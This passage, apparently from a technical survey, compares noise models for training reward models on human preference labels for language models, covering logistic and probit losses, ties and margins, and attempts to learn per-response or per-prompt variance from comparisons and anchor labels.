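### Logistic and Gaussian noise compared

The standard versions of the two models give quite different probabilities for the same gap, mostly because they use different scales. The difference between two standard Gumbel errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8, while the standard probit loss assumes a standard deviation of 1. Dividing the gap by 1.7 before applying $\Phi$ brings the two probability curves to within about 0.01 of each other everywhere.

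| Reward gap | Logistic probability | Standard normal probability | Normal probability, gap ÷ 1.7 | Loss from a contrary label, logistic | Loss from a contrary label, normal with gap ÷ 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.99997 | 0.991 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | almost 1 | 0.999999 | 8.0 | 13.6 |

The last two columns give the loss when an annotator prefers the response with the lower reward. Up to a gap of 2, they hardly differ. At a gap of 8, such a label has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 under the logistic model and about 1 in 800,000 under the matched normal model, so the losses are 8 and 13.6. As the gap grows, the logistic loss rises linearly, like absolute error on ratings, and the probit loss rises roughly with the square of the gap, like squared error. The slope of the loss determines how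 strongly one contrary label reduces the gap. It never exceeds 1 under the logistic loss, but under the matched probit loss it is already 2.9 at a gap of 8 and keeps growing. Since misclicks can happen however obvious the better response is, the logistic loss is the safer of the two, although a model of random label flips would handle misclicks more directly.

The choice between the logistic and probit models also matters when no label is an outlier. If A wins 999 of 1,000 comparisons, both models can fit that frequency exactly, but the logistic reward gap is 6.9 and the matched probit gap is 5.3. At a KL coefficient of 0.2, the difference between these gaps changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of nearly 4,000.

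Testing whether the logistic or the probit model gives the right gap between responses requires judgements of more than one pair. Three responses are enough in principle, because gaps add up. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.88, and B beats C with the same probability. The logistic model then predicts that A beats C with probability 0.982, and the probit model predicts 0.991. Even if the first two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about a thousand independent judgements of A against C to separate the predictions by two standard errors. Preference datasets rarely contain nearly that many judgements of one pair, so researchers tend to choose a model for convenience. Sun and colleagues say the logistic form is preferred in chess ratings because it is mathematically convenient and fits results better, but chess players play each other far more often than responses are compared.

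### Graded comparisons

Many annotators report how much better a response is as well as which one is better. Let $c$ be such a judgement, positive when A is better and larger when the preference is stronger. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, define a family of noise models for judgements of this kind. Each begins with a base distribution $f(c)$, which describes the judgements people would give for two equally good responses. A gap of $\Delta$ then multiplies the probability of each judgement by $e^{c\Delta}$, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

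$$p(c\mid\Delta)=\frac{f(c)\,e^{c\Delta}}{\int f(t)\,e^{t\Delta}\,dt}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dropping $\log f(c)$, which does not depend on the rewards, gives the loss

$$\ell(\Delta,c)=K(\Delta)-c\Delta,\qquad K(\Delta)=\log\int f(t)\,e^{t\Delta}\,dt.$$

Choosing the base distribution is therefore the same as choosing the loss. If $c$ can only be $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, each with base probability one half, then

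$$P\!\left(c=\tfrac12\mid\Delta\right)=\frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}}=\sigma(\Delta),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Fageot and colleagues write the outcomes as $1$ and $-1$ and equate the result with the usual formula, but the same steps then give $\sigma(2\Delta)$. That model fits the same data with rewards half as large.

If the base distribution is a standard Gaussian, the integral is $e^{\Delta^2/2}$, so $K(\Delta)=\Delta^2/2$ and

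$$\ell(\Delta,c)=\tfrac12\Delta^2-c\Delta=\tfrac12(\Delta-c)^2-\tfrac12c^2.$$

The last term does not depend on the gap, so maximising the likelihood minimises the squared error between the gap and the reported strength. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) applies the same family to language models and gives the loss for a uniform base distribution between $-1$ and $1$, where $K(\Delta)=\log(\sinh\Delta/\Delta)$.

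In each of these models, $K'(\Delta)$ is the predicted mean judgement and $K''(\Delta)$ is the predicted variance. The derivative of the loss is $K'(\Delta)-c$, so when a pair has several judgements, the best-fitting gap is the one whose predicted mean equals their average. Suppose four annotators judge a pair on the scale from $-1$ to $1$. If all four answer 0.2, the uniform model fits a gap of 0.62. If two answer 1 and two answer $-0.6$, the average is still 0.2, so the fitted gap is still 0.62.

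The standard error is also the same for both groups, 0.90 with four judgements. The usual formula calculates it from the curvature of the loss, $K''(\Delta)$, and the judgements do not appear in that term, so the assumed noise determines the standard error, as it does with ratings. A formula that used the observed spread would give 0 for the unanimous group and about 1.3 for the divided one.

### Ties, strength labels and margins

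The basic model does not allow ties, because two continuous perceived values are never exactly equal. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension assumes that annotators declare a tie when the perceived values differ by less than a threshold, $\log\lambda$ with $\lambda\ge1$. A then wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta-\log\lambda)$, B wins with probability $\sigma(-\Delta-\log\lambda)$, and the rest are ties. With $\lambda=2$, two equally good responses tie a third of the time. When $\Delta=1$, A wins 58 per cent of comparisons, B wins 16 per cent and 27 per cent are ties (figures rounded).

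Many developers drop the ties and apply the usual loss to the remaining comparisons. In this example, A wins 3.7 times as often as B, so the fitted gap would be $\log 3.7$, or 1.31 instead of 1. Counting each tie as half a win for both responses gives 0.90, which is closer to 1.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend the half-win idea to strength labels. They convert each label to a number $z$ between 0 and 1, say 0.75 for "slightly better", and use it as the target in the cross-entropy

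$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta=\log\frac{z}{1-z}$, which is a gap of 1.1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a tie. The method assumes that the average label matches the share of people who prefer A. Annotators break this assumption when they use "slightly better" to mean a small but obvious improvement, because nearly everyone would agree with them. Liu and colleagues propose guidelines that tell annotators to choose the label when they think 75 per cent of people would prefer the response, but people are not always good at predicting such percentages.

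If the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. When 80 per cent of people prefer A, a yes-or-no label has a variance of 0.16. A label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and a tie, scored as 0.5, with probability 0.4 has the same mean but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues tested this by training two small language models as reward models on labels simulated from the scores of a much larger model. For the Llama model with one billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7 per cent with two-level labels, 80.2 with three levels, 81.0 with five and 81.9 with the exact simulated probability. On held-out data like the training data, accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.8 per cent. The simulated labels had the right average by construction, so these are the gains one could hope for if annotators followed the guidelines perfectly.

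They consider the Rao–Kupper model needlessly complicated because policy training never uses the probability of a tie, and because five levels would need several thresholds that have to be tuned. The ordinal models in the previous section avoid this tuning by learning the thresholds from the data as cut-points. These models don't assume what share of the population "slightly better" refers to, but they do assume that all annotators have the same cut-points.

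Strength labels can also be used to set a margin $m$ in the pairwise loss. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues (2023) used $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) derive the same expression from Gumbel noise, under which $\sigma(\Delta-m)$ is the probability that the perceived value of A exceeds that of B by more than $m$.

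The margin loss scores each label by the probability that the perceived difference exceeds that label's margin. These probabilities do not form a noise model for the labels, because the events overlap. With margins of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", a perceived difference of 3.5 exceeds all three, but the annotator reports only one label. An ordinal model would give "better" the probability $\sigma(\Delta-2)-\sigma(\Delta-3)$, which is highest at a gap of 2.5. The margin loss for "better" keeps falling as the gap grows, so it sets no upper limit on the gap even when every annotator chooses "better".

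Margins also distort the predicted probabilities. If three quarters of annotators call A slightly better and a quarter call B slightly better, the usual loss fits a reward gap of 1.10 and predicts 0.75. With a margin of 1 on every label, the fitted gap is 1.78 and the predicted probability is 0.86. A developer may want the wider separation, but the logistic function of the gap then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer A.

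Another option is to multiply the whole loss by the strength, as in $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. A "much better" label then counts as three ordinary labels. If three people find A slightly better and one finds B much better, the weighted votes tie and the fitted reward gap is 0, whereas it would be 1.10 without weights. The developer may well want the reward to reflect strength of preference in this way. But as a noise model, the weighting treats one person's strong opinion as three independent opinions, so standard errors that count the weights as extra data will be too small.

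### Unanimous labels and unbounded gaps

If all ten annotators who compare A with B prefer A, the usual loss is $10\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's. The loss falls from 1.27 at a gap of 2 to 0.18 at a gap of 4 and 0.003 at a gap of 8. It never reaches a minimum, so maximum likelihood pushes the gap towards infinity. The probit loss behaves the same way.

Labels for a pair are usually unanimous in preference data, because most pairs have only one label. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. If every response had its own independent reward, training would widen the reward gap in every pair without limit. A reward model instead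 computes rewards from shared features, so similar comparisons with opposite labels limit how large the gaps become. This effect is much weaker in a network large enough to reproduce all its training labels.

Something other than the data must then decide how large the gaps become. Fageot and colleagues assume in advance that each reward comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, which adds $r^2/(2\tau^2)$ to the loss for each response. They prove that the best-fitting rewards then exist and are unique, and that any one new comparison has a bounded effect on them. For two responses and $n$ unanimous labels under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted gap satisfies $\Delta/(2\tau^2)=n\,\sigma(-\Delta)$:

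| Unanimous labels | Fitted gap, prior variance 1 | Fitted gap, prior variance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.13 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 5.83 |

Only the product $n\tau^2$ matters here, so multiplying the prior variance by ten has the same effect on the gap as collecting ten times as many labels. The prior also affects the standard error. With ten labels and a prior variance of 1, the gap of 2.13 has a standard error of 0.83 under a Gaussian approximation, and about a third of the precision comes from the prior. Developers who train large reward models more often rely on weight decay or early stopping. These also limit the gaps, but their assumptions about the rewards are harder to state.

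The tie experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how bad the predicted probabilities can become. They trained a Gemma model with two billion parameters on 32,768 comparisons without ties, and it picked the right response in 93.6 per cent of held-out comparisons. Its average cross-entropy, measured against probabilities from the larger reward model, was 6.48, whereas predicting 0.5 every time would have scored 0.69. With accuracy that good, so high a loss implies enormous reward gaps on pairs where the larger model's probability was far from 0 or 1. When a quarter of the training examples were ties, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60, while accuracy was 94.7 per cent. Training on ties pushes some gaps towards zero, and this seems to have kept the others smaller too. Ties did not reliably improve the ranking on new kinds of data. The Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench was 83.2 per cent without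 ties, and 84.9, 82.8 and 82.4 per cent when ties made up 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the training examples.

Graded comparisons do not remove the problem if the scale has a maximum. Bareilles and colleagues prove that in every generalised Bradley–Terry model with a strongest possible judgement, another judgement of that strength increases the gap, however large it already is. Squared error does not have this property. IPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preferences, uses the loss $(1-\Delta)^2$ when A wins and $(1+\Delta)^2$ when B wins. If a share $q$ of annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest at $\Delta=2q-1$. Unanimous labels give a gap of 1, and a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The gaps stay finite, but a comparison that everyone finds easy can no longer produce a larger gap than one that everyone finds hard but gets right.

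All these losses depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, so they have no term to prevent the chosen response's score from falling or the rejected one's from rising. When Bareilles and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama models directly on preferences, each of these sometimes happened after a training step.

### Experiments with different losses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their earlier work, question whether a reward model needs a noise model for comparisons. They argue that rewards only need to put responses in the right order if the aim is to pick the best of several. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison, and using the log-odds of winning as the reward.

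They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels instead of annotators. Each label was correct with probability $\sigma(k|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that model's scores for the two responses. Six values of $k$ from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38 down to 5 per cent. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. For each new prompt, each of them selected the response it scored highest out of 500, and the existing reward model then scored that response.

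With 40,000 labels, the Bradley–Terry models did better than the classifiers only when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, their performance fell faster than the classifiers' did. With $k=1$, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

The simulated labels followed logistic noise exactly at every noise level, so this result does not show that comparisons depart from it. The usual loss only had to absorb $k$ into the scale of the rewards. The Bradley–Terry models had the right noise model but still ranked responses less well, so having the right noise model evidently does not guarantee the best ranking from a limited number of labels. The test also measured only ranking. Stretching the high rewards leaves the best of 500 responses unchanged, but in training with a KL penalty it changes the odds $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ between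 responses. It would also make any error bar in the original units meaningless.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, so that same-prompt labels were mostly noise. However, the simulated annotator had the same noise scale for both kinds of comparison. People may find it much harder to compare responses across prompts, such as a good poem and a mediocre answer about tax, so the advantage could shrink or disappear with human labels.

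*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares squared error on ratings with pairwise losses, using human judgements. The annotators who rated the HelpSteer2 responses also compared them in pairs, marking one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie. Both methods could therefore use judgements of the same responses by the same people.

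Collecting both ratings and direct choices mattered because comparisons derived from ratings had worked poorly for pairwise training in early experiments. One reason is that ratings are coarser. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 per cent of the time. Ratings and choices can also differ in how noisy they are. If a reward gap of 1 gives response A a 73 per cent chance of winning a direct comparison, and ratings are twice as noisy, A would get the higher rating only about 62 per cent of the time, ignoring rounding.

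Economists have run into the same difficulty with people's choices between lotteries and their valuations of them. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that choices and valuations can favour different options across a population even when nobody's preferences change. Under their strictest assumptions about noise, only a fifth of 323 earlier experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. More powerful tests, on data that recorded both choices and valuations for each person, rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of groups, so noise probably does not explain all of the differences between choices and valuations.

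Before training, Wang and colleagues applied the HelpSteer2 cleaning rule to the comparisons, which removed 10 per cent of the pairs. They also dropped pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, 22 per cent of the total. Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Like dropping ties, this is likely to widen the learned gaps, because it removes many of the pairs that annotators found hard to separate. It left 6,766 pairs for training. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their RewardBench scores were:

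| Training loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Usual pairwise loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Pairwise loss with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Pairwise loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best of these models reached 94.1 after a further adjustment and led the benchmark on 1 October 2024. With 2,985 test comparisons, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between squared error (93.0) and the strength-weighted pairwise loss (92.7) is too small to interpret. The usual pairwise loss, the only one of the four that discarded information about strength, did somewhat worse. The pairwise loss with a margin used that information but did no better than the usual loss when training started from the language model.

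Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would leave its RewardBench score unchanged but raise a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.99995. The results are therefore useful for choosing a loss that ranks responses well, but they provide no evidence on whether Gaussian or logistic noise describes the annotators better.

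## Learning a variance for each response, and what comparisons cannot reveal

The usual pairwise loss assumes the same noise for every response, so it treats a blunt answer that half its readers love and half hate exactly like a bland answer that everyone finds mediocre, if the two have the same average appeal. Several groups have built reward models that output a variance for each response as well as a mean. Ratings can, at least in principle, determine both numbers, but comparisons alone cannot, and developers mostly have comparisons.

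### A mean and a variance for each response

The Thurstone model can give each response its own noise scale. Let the perceived value of response A have mean $r_A$ and standard deviation $s_A$, and that of B have mean $r_B$ and deviation $s_B$. If the two are independent, their difference has variance $s_A^2+s_B^2$, so

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

Learning a variance for each response requires only a small change to the network. A second linear layer takes the same internal representation as the reward layer and outputs either the variance, constrained to be non-negative, or the logarithm of the standard deviation. Training still maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices.

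If responses A and B have mean rewards of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, A wins only 59 per cent of the time. The usual loss can also fit a 59 per cent preference, but only by shrinking the reward gap.

### What a preference probability leaves open

| Gap between means | Deviation of A | Deviation of B | Probability of preferring A |
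|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |

The agreement between the first two rows is an instance of a general result that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) states as a proposition. Adding a constant $a$ to every mean leaves the difference $r_A-r_B$ unchanged. Multiplying every mean and every deviation by a positive factor $k$ changes the numerator to $k(r_A-r_B)$ and the denominator to $\sqrt{k^2s_A^2+k^2s_B^2}=k\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$, so $k$ cancels. The original and altered models therefore give every possible comparison the same probability, so the means and deviations are not identifiable from any number of comparisons.

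Annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt. No comparison then links two prompts, so $a$ and $k$ can differ from one prompt to the next. One model could assign deviations of 1 on poetry and 10 on arithmetic, another could assign the reverse, and their predictions could still agree on every comparison in the dataset. A real network shares weights across prompts, so training will produce some relation between its deviations on poetry and on arithmetic, but that relation comes from the architecture and the training procedure, not from the annotators.

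The choice of $k$ is harmless for predicting preferences but not for policy training. At a KL coefficient of 0.2, doubling a reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the odds between two responses from 148:1 to about 22,000:1.

Comparisons determine even less when there are few responses per prompt. A single pair gives one probability for four unknown numbers, which is why the deviations in the third row of the table can be so unequal. In general, $n$ responses to a prompt have $2n$ unknown means and deviations, or $2n-2$ after we fix $a$ and $k$ by convention, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare. The number of pairs first equals the number of unknowns at four responses, when both are six. To determine the deviations from one prompt's comparisons alone, a developer would therefore need judgements of all six pairs among four responses, from enough annotators to estimate each probability well.

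The last two rows of the table concern responses with equal means, where the variance has no effect. Annotators split evenly between two bland answers, and also between two divisive ones. Comparisons with a third response can help. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, but 76 per cent prefer A to C and only 62 per cent prefer B to C. Constant noise cannot produce these figures, because A and B would have equal rewards and do equally well against C. If we take the gap between the means of A and C as the unit, the standard deviation of B must lie between about 3.0 and 3.3, and that of A between 0 and 1.4. We can therefore tell from the comparisons that B is more divisive than A, but not how much of the remaining noise belongs to A and how much to C.

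### Learning the variance from ratings

Ratings have a unit. If a response gets an average of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1, both figures are in points on the scale, and rescaling them would contradict the data. Lou and colleagues train their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) on the HelpSteer2 ratings. It outputs a mean and a log standard deviation for each rated attribute. The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and the sum of their variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

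They tried two losses. One is the Gaussian likelihood with a predicted noise scale. The other draws a random score $r+\alpha s$ from the predicted distribution, where $\alpha$ is a standard Gaussian number, and penalises its squared distance from the actual rating $y$. Averaged over the draws, this second loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[(r+\alpha s-y)^2\big]=(r-y)^2+s^2,$$

which is lowest at $s=0$ however much the annotators disagree. It nevertheless gave the better rankings. When they started from Skywork's reward model, the sampled loss scored 92.9 per cent on RewardBench, an otherwise identical model without a variance output scored 92.0, and the likelihood version scored 91.7. When they started from a weaker reward model, the scores were 89.9, 88.3 and 87.6. Their best benchmark results therefore come from a loss that pushes the variance towards zero, and a variance learned by likelihood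 seems to have cost a little accuracy. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version wherever they needed an uncertainty estimate.

Knowing the variance's unit doesn't tell us what kind of uncertainty it measures. Lou and colleagues also tested URM on numerical calculations, as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, and it predicted larger variances there than on familiar prompts. This is useful for flagging unreliable rewards. But people rarely disagree about the answer to a calculation, so the larger variance must come at least partly from the model's lack of knowledge, even though its design treats the variance as aleatoric.

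### Logistic noise around an uncertain reward

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, try to learn the variance from comparisons alone. In their model, known as PURM, each response has a Gaussian reward, and the logistic function turns the difference between two rewards into a preference probability. The probability of preferring A is the average over all possible differences $z$:

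$$P(A\succ B)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(r_A-r_B,\;s_A^2+s_B^2)}\big[\sigma(z)\big].$$

This average has no simple formula, so training estimates it from random draws of $z$.

The logistic function contributes noise of a fixed size, so doubling all the means and deviations now changes the prediction. A gap of 1 with deviations of 1 gives 0.68, and a gap of 2 with deviations of 2 gives 0.73. That looks like a solution, but a gap of 1 with no reward variance at all also gives 0.73. The general pattern is easiest to see by replacing $\sigma(z)$ with the nearly identical curve $\Phi(z/1.7)$, which turns the average into

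$$P(A\succ B)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{2.9+s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

This is the earlier Gaussian formula with about 1.45 added to each response's variance. Doubling every mean still leaves the probabilities almost unchanged if each variance goes from $s^2$ to $4(s^2+1.45)-1.45$. The fixed noise sets a minimum for the total variance, but above that minimum the comparisons still barely constrain the scale. In principle, the small difference between the two curves could determine the scale, but only with far more judgements per pair than preference datasets contain.

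Sun, Cheng and colleagues explain the learned variance through the shape of the logistic function, which bends downwards for positive gaps and upwards for negative ones. A smaller variance makes the label more probable when the predicted gap favours the response the annotator chose, and a larger variance does so when the gap favours the other response. In their view, this matches the intuition that a model should be confident where it is right. The variance therefore depends on which training labels the network has fitted. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, the model can fit that split with any variance by adjusting the gap.

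They do not use the standard deviation itself as the uncertainty, arguing that its size only means something relative to the differences between means. They use the overlap between two reward distributions instead, as measured by the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

$$\mathrm{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2s_As_B}{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r_A-r_B)^2}{4(s_A^2+s_B^2)}\right).$$

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with a large sample of other responses. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same $k$ leaves the overlap unchanged, which is an advantage. But a factor or added constant that differs between prompts does change the average overlap, because the sample includes responses to other prompts.

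The average overlap also depends heavily on the mean. Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and the sample contains responses with rewards of $-4$, 0 and 4. A response with reward 0 then has an average overlap of 0.42, one with reward 4 has 0.38, and one with reward 8 has 0.05. The response with reward 8, which is higher than any reward in the sample, therefore counts as the most certain, though it may well be the one that the reward model overrates most.

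In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PURM reached 84.2 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 82.9 for the usual pairwise loss and 84.8 for the average of five ordinary reward models. The variance output did not harm ranking and may have improved it. To test the uncertainty, Sun, Cheng and colleagues randomly reversed a share of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty rose as the share approached one half and fell beyond it, while the spread within two kinds of ensemble did not follow this pattern.

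A model with constant variance would probably pass this test too, if one measured its uncertainty by overlap. When reversals are the only noise, the best-fitting logistic gap is 2.2 with 10 per cent of labels reversed, 0.85 with 30 per cent and 0 with half. With both standard deviations fixed at 1, these gaps give overlaps of 0.55, 0.91 and 1 within each pair, so the means alone can produce the rise and the fall. Random reversals affect all responses equally, so the test doesn't show whether the model can identify the responses on which annotators are noisiest.

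PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. Here too, the overlap could have grown because the means moved closer together. Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that subtracting the overlap from the reward produced better policies than subtracting the standard deviation, which fits their view that the standard deviation alone is hard to interpret.

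Other reward models don't assume a Gaussian distribution. A categorical model gives each response a probability for each of several quality levels. In an energy-based model, the network assigns an energy to every possible reward, and the probability of a reward is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$. Either distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp of annotators, so it can describe a divisive response better than a single Gaussian does. But a comparison depends only on which perceived value is higher. Renumbering five quality levels from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 50 changes no preference probability, but it changes the means and variances a great deal. More flexible distributions therefore need outside information even more than Gaussians do. According to Fang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues provide some of this information in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*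 (2026) by training a categorical model with coarse quality labels.

### Two thresholds that fix the scale

Fang and colleagues use similar labels to identify the Gaussian model. They choose two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, and label each response according to whether its value reaches each of them. They call these anchor labels. Under the Gaussian model, a response with mean $r$ and deviation $s$ passes threshold $\tau_i$ with probability

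$$q_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_i}{s}\right).$$

Let $z_i=\Phi^{-1}(q_i)$, the point at which the normal distribution function equals $q_i$. Then $r-\tau_1=s\,z_1$ and $r-\tau_2=s\,z_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $r$, which gives

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are $-1$ and 1, and a response passes the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.5. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the standard deviation is about 2 and the mean is 1.

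The threshold values are still a convention. With thresholds of $-10$ and 10, the same probabilities would give a mean of 10 and a deviation of 20. But all prompts now share one zero and one unit, so a developer can meaningfully compare a deviation on poetry with one on arithmetic. The solution is also sensitive to the probabilities. If 0.84 were really 0.80, the deviation would be 2.4 instead of 2. Each response therefore needs many labels, or the network must pool the labels of similar responses. Fang and colleagues prove, under smoothness assumptions, that the errors in both the mean and the deviation shrink at a rate determined by the smaller of the two datasets, comparisons or anchor labels.

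In the simulations, each anchor label came from a random value with a known mean and standard deviation. The anchored model recovered both, but the model trained on comparisons alone did not. The anchored model kept a clear advantage even when 40 per cent of the anchor labels were wrong.

Preference datasets rarely contain labels of this kind, so for the experiments on real data Fang and colleagues got them from other models. One source was a Skywork reward model. The others were two DeepSeek language models, which rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities such as factual correctness and clarity. The thresholds lay at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They trained Llama models on four datasets with several votes per comparison, using the share of votes as a soft label and leaving out exact ties. In three of the datasets the votes came from people, and in PersonalLLM they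 came from ten reward models. The accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent, include:

| Training data and model size | Usual pairwise loss | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion | 44.7 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
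| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |

Without anchors, the variance output helped in some settings and hurt in others. The anchored models did better than models trained with the usual loss in every row. However, the gain was tiny on PersonalLLM, and the largest gain was over a baseline that did worse than guessing. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored one-billion-parameter models were at most 1.3 points more accurate than those trained with the usual loss.

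It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from identifying the variance. The Skywork model scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, well above every model trained with its labels, so those labels carry a lot of information about which responses are good, which none of the baselines had. A constant-noise model trained on the same comparisons and anchor labels would be the natural control. But copying the anchor model does not explain all of the improvement, because an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on MultiPref with labels from the smaller DeepSeek model reached 83.1 per cent, above the DeepSeek model's own 81.7.

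### What the variance means when a model supplies the anchors

The proof assumes that an anchor label and a preference both come from the same noisy perceived value, which is true in the simulations. On real data, the anchor model gives each response a single score, with no annotator involved and little or no randomness. If the network could predict that score exactly, it would minimise the anchor loss for almost every response by making the deviation as small as possible. Where it can't, a larger deviation lowers the loss. The learned deviation therefore depends partly on how hard the anchor model's scores are to predict.

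The learned variance also reflects conflicts between the anchor model and the annotators. Suppose the anchor labels hold the means of A and B at 1 and $-1$, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer A. If the two standard deviations are equal, the preference formula requires each to be about 5.6. People may disagree that much about these responses, or they may only see a smaller difference in quality than the anchor model does. If every annotator preferred B and the means stayed fixed, the model would fit the data best by raising both deviations until the predicted probability was close to one half, so it would record a unanimous judgement as high variance. In practice the means would move as well, since Fang and colleagues gave the anchor loss a weight of only 0.1.

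The Skywork anchors have a further weakness, which is that their scores may not be comparable across prompts. Lou and colleagues class an earlier Skywork reward model among those trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the newer one also learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, its training did not determine how scores for different prompts relate. Percentiles taken across all prompts would then depend on an arbitrary zero and unit for each prompt. This objection applies less to DeepSeek's ratings, which are at least judgements on a common scale. Anchor labels from several people per response would avoid both problems but cost considerably more.

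Fang and colleagues point out that the means and deviations are strongly correlated in the model without anchors, and that anchors weaken the correlation. This suggests that, with anchors, the deviations carry information that the means do not. Comparing the learned deviations with repeated human ratings of the same responses could test whether that information is about human disagreement.

### One noise scale for each prompt

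A more modest aim is to learn one noise scale per prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) attempts this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward is, up to a constant for each prompt, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

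With a scale $b$ for the prompt, the preference probability is $\sigma(\Delta/b)$, so choices alone determine only the ratio of the reward gap $\Delta$ to $b$. Khorasani and colleagues bring in strength labels as margins. Their main loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta-m}{b}\right),$$

where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. The margin is a known quantity in units of reward, so it could in principle fix the scale. They also test a version that subtracts the margin after the division, $\Delta/b-m$, which puts the margin in units of noise. The score then becomes positive only when the gap exceeds $mb$, so a noisier prompt demands a larger gap.

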